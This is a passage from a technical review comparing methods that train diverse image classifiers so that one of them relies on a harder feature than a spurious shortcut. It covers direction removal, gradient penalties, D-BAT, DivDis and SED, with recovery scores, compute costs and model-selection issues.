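Both methods assume that the simple feature lies in a few directions and that removing those directions leaves the complex feature intact. To see when this is true, suppose that colour c and shape s are each +1 or −1, that c = s in every training image, and that the first model is linear.

| Input | First model's weights | What the second model receives | What it can learn |
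|---|---|---|---|
| (c, s) | (1, 0) | (0, s) | Shape |
| (c, s) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Nothing |
| (c, c, s) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, s) | Shape |
| (c, c, s) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, c, s) | Colour or shape |

The model with weights (1, 1) uses colour and shape equally. Every training image is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so removing that direction turns every image into (0, 0) and leaves nothing to learn from. Gradient descent finds this model if it starts from zero weights, because colour and shape are equally useful. Removal therefore depends on the first model having an extreme simplicity bias. The theorem guarantees this bias by assuming that no single cut on any other feature can separate the classes, so a linear weight on those features doesn't help.

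If the directions of the simple and complex features partly overlap, removing the simple one weakens the complex one. If colour lies along (1, 0) and shape along (0.6, 0.8), removing the colour direction leaves 80% of the shape signal. If shape lies along (0.95, 0.31), only 31% is left, and the second model has to find it among the noise in the images. Colour and shape could easily overlap like this in a photograph, because both depend on the same pixels. The digit-and-vehicle images are an unusually favourable test because the digit and the vehicle sit side by side and share no pixels.

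Redundancy causes the opposite problem. When the input contains the colour twice, as in the three-pixel example, removing the direction used by a first model with weights (1, 0, 0) leaves one copy, and the simplicity bias then favours colour again. When Teney and colleagues trained models one after another, successive models similarly relied on different pixels of the same digit.

A real digit is also redundant in ways that no single direction captures. A network with hidden layers can recognise it from its average shape, edges, curves or empty areas. Yunis's pictures of the first-layer weights indicate that the digit occupied far more than three directions. In the first round, the two leading directions looked like templates for the digits. In later rounds, the weights picked out finer and finer curves in the digit half. They responded strongly to the photograph only when little more than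 fine detail was left there.

Choosing how many directions to remove involves a trade-off. Removing too few means the second model can still use the simple feature, as seems to have happened with OrthoP on the digit-and-vehicle images. Removing more eventually eliminates the digit, but it also damages the complex feature where the two overlap.

### Directions inside a network

Later layers pose another problem because their inputs are hidden units, and training determines what those units represent. If unit 7 encodes colour in one round and the program blocks that direction, the next network can encode colour in unit 12 instead, which satisfies the restriction without losing any information.

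Yunis suspects that something like this happened in a test on larger networks. The test used ten ResNet-18 networks, trained one after another on small images from ten ImageNet classes. After each round, the method removed a share of the singular directions. A linear classifier using the features of all ten networks reached 30.4% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, compared with 29.8% for ten ordinary networks and 25.1% for one network four times as wide. The middle layers of the restricted networks were also about as similar to one another as those of ordinary networks, by a measure that ignores the order of the units.

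Penalising that similarity directly worked better, raising accuracy to 35.7%. The same penalty did not improve small language models. None of these larger tests involved complete correlation, so they show how much useful information the collections contained, but not whether any network had switched from a simple feature to a complex one.

### Doing without unlabelled images

Yunis objects to D-BAT and DivDis because they need examples from the data the model will later be used on. Removing directions does not need such examples. It also avoids the problems of getting the share of conflicts right and of models learning to recognise the unlabelled set.

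The user still has to decide how many directions to remove and which network to keep. Accuracy on ordinary validation images is not a reliable basis for these choices, because in Yunis's experiment it was highest at the start, when the networks relied on the digit. Finding a better round would again require a few labelled images in which the digit and the vehicle conflict.

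## How much of the complex feature is recovered, and at what cost

Yunis's late networks recognised roughly 65% of vehicles, D-BAT's second model recognised 73.3%, and the best of 96 models with the 2021 gradient penalty recognised 61.7%. These figures can't be used to rank the three methods, because some of the networks could have recognised vehicles much better than others regardless of method.

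### Recovery on a common scale

Comparing each accuracy with what the architecture can achieve removes part of this problem:

recovery = (accuracy − chance) / (attainable accuracy − chance)

Accuracy here means randomised-feature accuracy. Recovery is 0 for guessing and 1 for the attainable accuracy. For the vehicles in the four-picture collages, 96 models with the gradient penalty give a recovery of (61.7 − 50) / (68.7 − 50) = 0.63. The table gives the recovery of the best model for each picture, always chosen by oracle selection.

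| Collection | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 32 ordinary models with dropout | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 2021 penalty, 8 models | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 2021 penalty, 32 models | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 2021 penalty, 96 models | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 2022 method, 8 models, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With dropout, which here blanked out a random half of the pixels during training, the best model recovered 0.26 of the vehicle feature, although Teney and colleagues write that models with the usual regularisers never beat chance on these three pictures. Eight penalised models reached only 0.31. The test sets are too large for the dropout result to be luck, so a small part of the recovery on vehicles may not need any pressure on the models to differ.

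The 1.02 shows that attainable accuracy isn't a strict ceiling. Attainable accuracy is measured from training runs that are somewhat noisy, and here it is compared with the best of eight models.

Noise also matters more for hard features. The vehicle scale spans only 18.7 points, so the standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs with 96 models becomes 0.06 on the recovery scale. Results vary much more between experiments. When Teney's group reran the 2021 penalty with eight models in 2022, recovery on the house numbers was 0.08, compared with 0.81 the first time.

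Recovery can also be misleading if a model mixes features. The rule "1 only if both are 1" scores 75% on each feature, which is a recovery of 0.5 for both if the attainable accuracy is 100%. Checking accuracy on the simple feature as well helps detect such a mixture, and it rules one out for the best house-number model in the collections of 32.

### The methods side by side

For most other methods, there isn't enough data to calculate recovery. Pagliardini and colleagues, for example, don't report what accuracy their LeNets could attain on cars and trucks alone. If it were 80%, D-BAT's 73.3% would be a recovery of 0.78. If it were 95.4%, the accuracy GoogLeNet reaches, the recovery would be 0.51.

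Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on similar collages, but with different networks. Their eight comparison models had 3,394 weights each (27,152 in total), while each network in the 2021 experiments had at least 4,096 in its first layer alone. The attainable accuracies from 2021 therefore don't apply to their results.

The next table gives recovery where it can be calculated and the raw result elsewhere. The datasets and architectures differ between rows, so the table isn't a ranking.

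| Method | What has to differ | Extra data for training | Models | How the reported model was selected | Result for the harder feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 2021 | Input gradients at training images | None | 96 | Best on the test set | Recovery 0.63 on vehicles in collages |
| Gradient penalty, 2022, fine-tuned | Input gradients, then the pixels each model receives | Unlabelled collages in all combinations | 8 | Best on the test set | Recovery 0.94 on vehicles in collages |
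| D-BAT | Predictions on unlabelled images | Unlabelled images with conflicting features | 2 | Best on labelled images with random digits | 73.3% on vehicles below digits |
| DivDis | Predictions, made independent | Unlabelled images with conflicting features | 2 heads | A few labelled images | Over 75% on vehicles below digits |
| ACE | Predictions on a minimum share of examples | Unlabelled examples and an estimate of how many conflict | 2 heads | The head that answers "no" when the heads disagree | About 0.98 at detecting tampering (0.5 is guessing) |
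| DiffDiv | Predictions on generated images | None, but a generator to train | 100 | No selection | At most 2 of 100 models used shape |
| SED | Predictions on hard training images | None | 4 | Best of the four | 83.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds |
| OrthoP | Input directions | None | 2 | Average of both | No separate measurement |
| Repeated removal (Yunis) | Directions in each layer's weights | None | Up to 50 in turn | Late rounds | Very roughly 65% on vehicles beside digits |

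The first two rows are the closest to a fair comparison, since they use the same kind of collage and have almost identical attainable accuracies on vehicles (68.7% and 68.6%). But the 2022 method used unlabelled images, which the 2021 penalty didn't. The Waterbirds result isn't comparable with the others, because its training images include exceptions to the correlation and ordinary training already scores 76.5%.

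### Computation

Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single laptop with a GeForce GTX 1050 Ti graphics processor, which easily trained 96 models at once because the models were tiny. On photographs, the models shared one frozen ResNet, so each photograph passed through the large network only once, however many classifiers there were. On BAR, each classifier trained for just 200 steps. The researchers lacked the computing power to try full-size networks, so their experiments give little indication of how much those would need.

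D-BAT trains a complete network for each model. Each training step for the second model also needs a batch of unlabelled images and the first model's predictions on them. The LeNet experiments took little compute, but training and tuning on the three realistic datasets took about two weeks on a V100. Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 60 epochs on Camelyon17, 300 on Waterbirds and 600 on Office-Home, and tried six or seven values of the penalty weight α on each.

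An ensemble of n models has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 28 for 8 models, 496 for 32 and 4,560 for 96. On the collages, going from 32 to 96 models multiplied the number of pairs by about nine but raised recovery by only 0.03 on vehicles and by less than 0.1 on the other two pictures.

For the 2021 penalty, however, a program doesn't have to go through the pairs one by one, because

Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ = ‖Σᵢ ∇gᵢ‖² − Σᵢ ‖∇gᵢ‖²

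The sum of the dot products between every pair of gradients, with each pair counted once in each order, equals the squared length of the summed gradients minus the squared length of each gradient. For the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sum is (2, 1), and the result is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, which is twice their dot product of 1. Calculated this way, the computation grows in proportion to the number of models, which is how Teney and colleagues describe their method.

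D-BAT's loss allows no such shortcut because it takes a logarithm for every pair of models. The earlier models stay fixed, so a program could store their predictions on the unlabelled set, but it would still have to train every network. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that D-BAT with 64 models needs too much computation to be practical. SED avoids the problem by comparing one random pair per batch.

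Gradient penalties require extra computation because training has to differentiate twice. The penalty contains the derivative of the output with respect to the input, and training then takes the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. For a network that computes w₁ × w₂ × x, the input gradient is w₁ × w₂, and the derivative of that with respect to w₁ is w₂. Ordinary training already computes most of what the first derivative requires, so the second derivative accounts for most of the extra computation.

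Training fewer layers saves computation but can limit diversity. Rubinstein and colleagues compared SED ensembles that trained either the last layer or the last two layers of each model. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was almost the same (48.2% and 48.1%), but the score for distinguishing unfamiliar photographs from ImageNet photographs was 0.928 with one layer and 0.941 with two. In their explanation, training a single linear layer is a convex problem, so different starting points lead to much the same solution and the penalty is less able to make the models differ.

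The penalty weight also has to be tuned again when the number of models changes, because a weight that works for 8 models may be wrong for 96. If the penalty sums over all pairs, each model appears in 7 terms in a collection of 8 and in 95 terms in a collection of 96. If it averages over the pairs, as DivDis does, its effect on each model shrinks as the collection grows. The best pretrained network also varies between datasets, and a search over ten networks and six penalty weights would already take 60 training runs.

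### Labels and unlabelled data

None of the methods can both recover the intended feature and identify which model uses it from the training set alone. They need extra information, which may be used during training, when tuning the penalty, or when choosing a model. The table above shows only part of this information.

Teney and colleagues chose the strength of the 2021 penalty on BAR by accuracy on the out-of-distribution test set, so the method may not be the least demanding, even though it trains on the labelled images only. On PACS, they also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training the ResNet shared by the penalised and ordinary classifiers. Because both use the same ResNet, this doesn't favour the penalty, but it makes the absolute accuracies optimistic.

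D-BAT's results with unlabelled images of a different kind from the test images also depend on validation data that resembles the test data. In the experiment with digits above frogs and cats, the validation set that Pagliardini and colleagues used to choose the better model contained labelled cars and trucks with random digits. On Office-Home, the validation images were ordinary photographs like those in the test, even when the unlabelled images were artworks. A user with no data resembling the test data would have to choose a model some other way.

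Since some extra information is unavoidable, Teney and colleagues argue that it's better to need it only at the end, when choosing among the trained models. Other approaches attach it to every training example, for instance by recording which environment each image came from. Choosing a trained model can instead take a small labelled set, or an expert who looks at which part of the image each model responds to. This is an advantage if there are few models and they differ clearly, as with the two heads of DivDis.

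Finding the model that recognises vehicles is harder when there are 96 weak models. Suppose a user has 16 labelled collages in which the four pictures vary independently. A model that recognises 61.7% of vehicles will get about 10 of the 16 right. If the other 95 models were guessing independently, the best of them would get about 13 right by chance, and the user would pick that one. With 400 labels, the best guesser would score about 56%, and the vehicle model would usually score higher. This somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because models that use the digit all give nearly the same answers, so there are fewer independent chances of a high score. Still, using more models requires more labels as well as more computation.

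### What oracle selection can show

Oracle selection shows whether the collection contains a good model, but not whether anyone could find it without labels from the test distribution. If even the best of 32 ordinary models is at chance on the house numbers, no selection strategy can help, and the problem lies in training. If the best of 96 penalised models recovers 0.87 of that feature, training has produced a good model.

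Teney and colleagues defend selecting a model on the test set by treating training and selection as separate problems. They report what a perfect selection strategy would achieve, so that the result also covers strategies not yet invented. They add that in a real application, the user would select a model using separate out-of-distribution validation data.

In an earlier review, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that any method for datasets like PACS include a selection strategy. Teney and colleagues reply that published methods have already gone through a hidden selection, since papers without an improvement on the test set rarely appear. They add that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the tested methods lost their advantage without tuning on test data. That's a fair criticism of the other methods, but a user still can't expect to get the oracle figure. It is better to compare that figure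 with the results of ordinary models under the same oracle, which Teney and colleagues also report.

Even that comparison could favour the penalty unfairly. The best member of a more varied collection tends to score higher even if the average stays the same, so oracle selection rewards any increase in spread, useful or not. Their averages show how much this matters:

| Dataset | Average model: ordinary | Penalised | Best of 64: ordinary | Penalised |
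|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 62.0 | 64.4 | 64.9 | 67.1 |
| PACS | 82.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 84.2 |

On PACS, the best model gained 1.3 points, of which 0.9 came from the rise in the average and 0.4 from a wider gap between the average and the best. On BAR, that gap narrowed from 2.9 to 2.7 points. The whole collection improved by about as much as its best member, so oracle selection didn't create these gains, and they don't seem to come from finding one exceptional model either.

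The model chosen on the PACS paintings also did well on a second dataset, VLCS, which suggests that it doesn't merely happen to suit the PACS test images. The result is weaker evidence for choosing models by their PACS scores in general. Across the other seven methods in the same comparison, the correlation between the chosen model's PACS score and its VLCS score is only about 0.12. The user would also still need labelled paintings to choose a model this way.

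### Accuracy on familiar data

A model that switches to the complex feature usually becomes less accurate on images like the training data. For example, if blue sky predicts birds almost perfectly in the training photographs but a bird's shape is sometimes ambiguous, a model that relies on shape will make mistakes on those photographs that a model relying on sky won't. Teney and colleagues point out that this loss of accuracy follows from the features themselves and isn't necessarily a defect in training.

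The collages are an extreme case. On ordinary collages, where all four pictures agree with the label, a digit model scores 99.7%. A model that used only the vehicle, as well as the architecture allows, would score about 69%, and it could fit the training labels only by memorising them. The penalty therefore has to outweigh a large increase in training loss, which makes it harder to claim that all the models fit the data equally well.

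Sometimes the loss of accuracy brings little improvement. When Rubinstein and colleagues tested how well ensembles detect unfamiliar photographs, the best SED ensemble scored 0.941 on the OpenImages photographs and classified 82.9% of normal ImageNet images correctly. The DivDis ensemble scored 0.939 and classified 85.2% correctly. An improvement of 0.002 hardly seems worth losing 2.3 points of accuracy, although SED had a clearer advantage on corrupted images.

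### Averaging the collection or choosing one model

Averaging helps when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But when two colour models and one shape model vote on a blue square, the colour models always outvote the shape model.

Even with one model of each kind, the averaged prediction depends on which model is more confident. Suppose the intended answer for a blue square is 1, and the colour model gives that answer a probability of 0.01 while the shape model gives it 0.9. The average is 0.455, which is below 0.5, so the pair answers 0. A model that uses a simple, reliable feature will often be more confident, and averaging then favours the feature that the second model was supposed to replace.

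The published results follow this pattern fairly well. The first four rows below use validation images to choose the better of two models, while the last four use oracle selection. All figures are percentages.

| Collection and test | Chosen model | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| D-BAT, Camelyon17, unlabelled test images | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| D-BAT, Camelyon17, unlabelled images from another hospital | 88.8 | 85.9 |
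| D-BAT, Office-Home | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| 64 models with gradient penalty, BAR | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| 64 models with gradient penalty, PACS | 84.2 | 82.5 |
| 5 models with D-BAT's loss, ImageNet-A | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| 5 ordinary models with varied settings, ImageNet-A | 38.5 | 39.9 |

Averaging the models' predictions lowered accuracy on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, where D-BAT's second model was better than its first. It raised accuracy on Office-Home and ImageNet-A, where no model was clearly better than the others. On Office-Home, averaging two ordinary models gave the same 1.6-point gain as averaging the two D-BAT models, so D-BAT's penalty didn't cause the gain there.

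On PACS, the average of 64 penalised models scored 82.5%, slightly below the 82.9% that a model picked at random would score. Teney and colleagues state that they don't intend their collections for averaging.

Averaging predictions also requires running every model on each input. Averaging the models' weights instead produces a single network, which takes less compute to run. When Rubinstein and colleagues did this with five SED models, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 46.1%, compared with 48.7% for averaged predictions and 44.7% for a single model. With 50 models, averaging the weights gave 46.5% and averaging the predictions gave 53.8%, so weight averaging lost most of the benefit of the larger ensemble.
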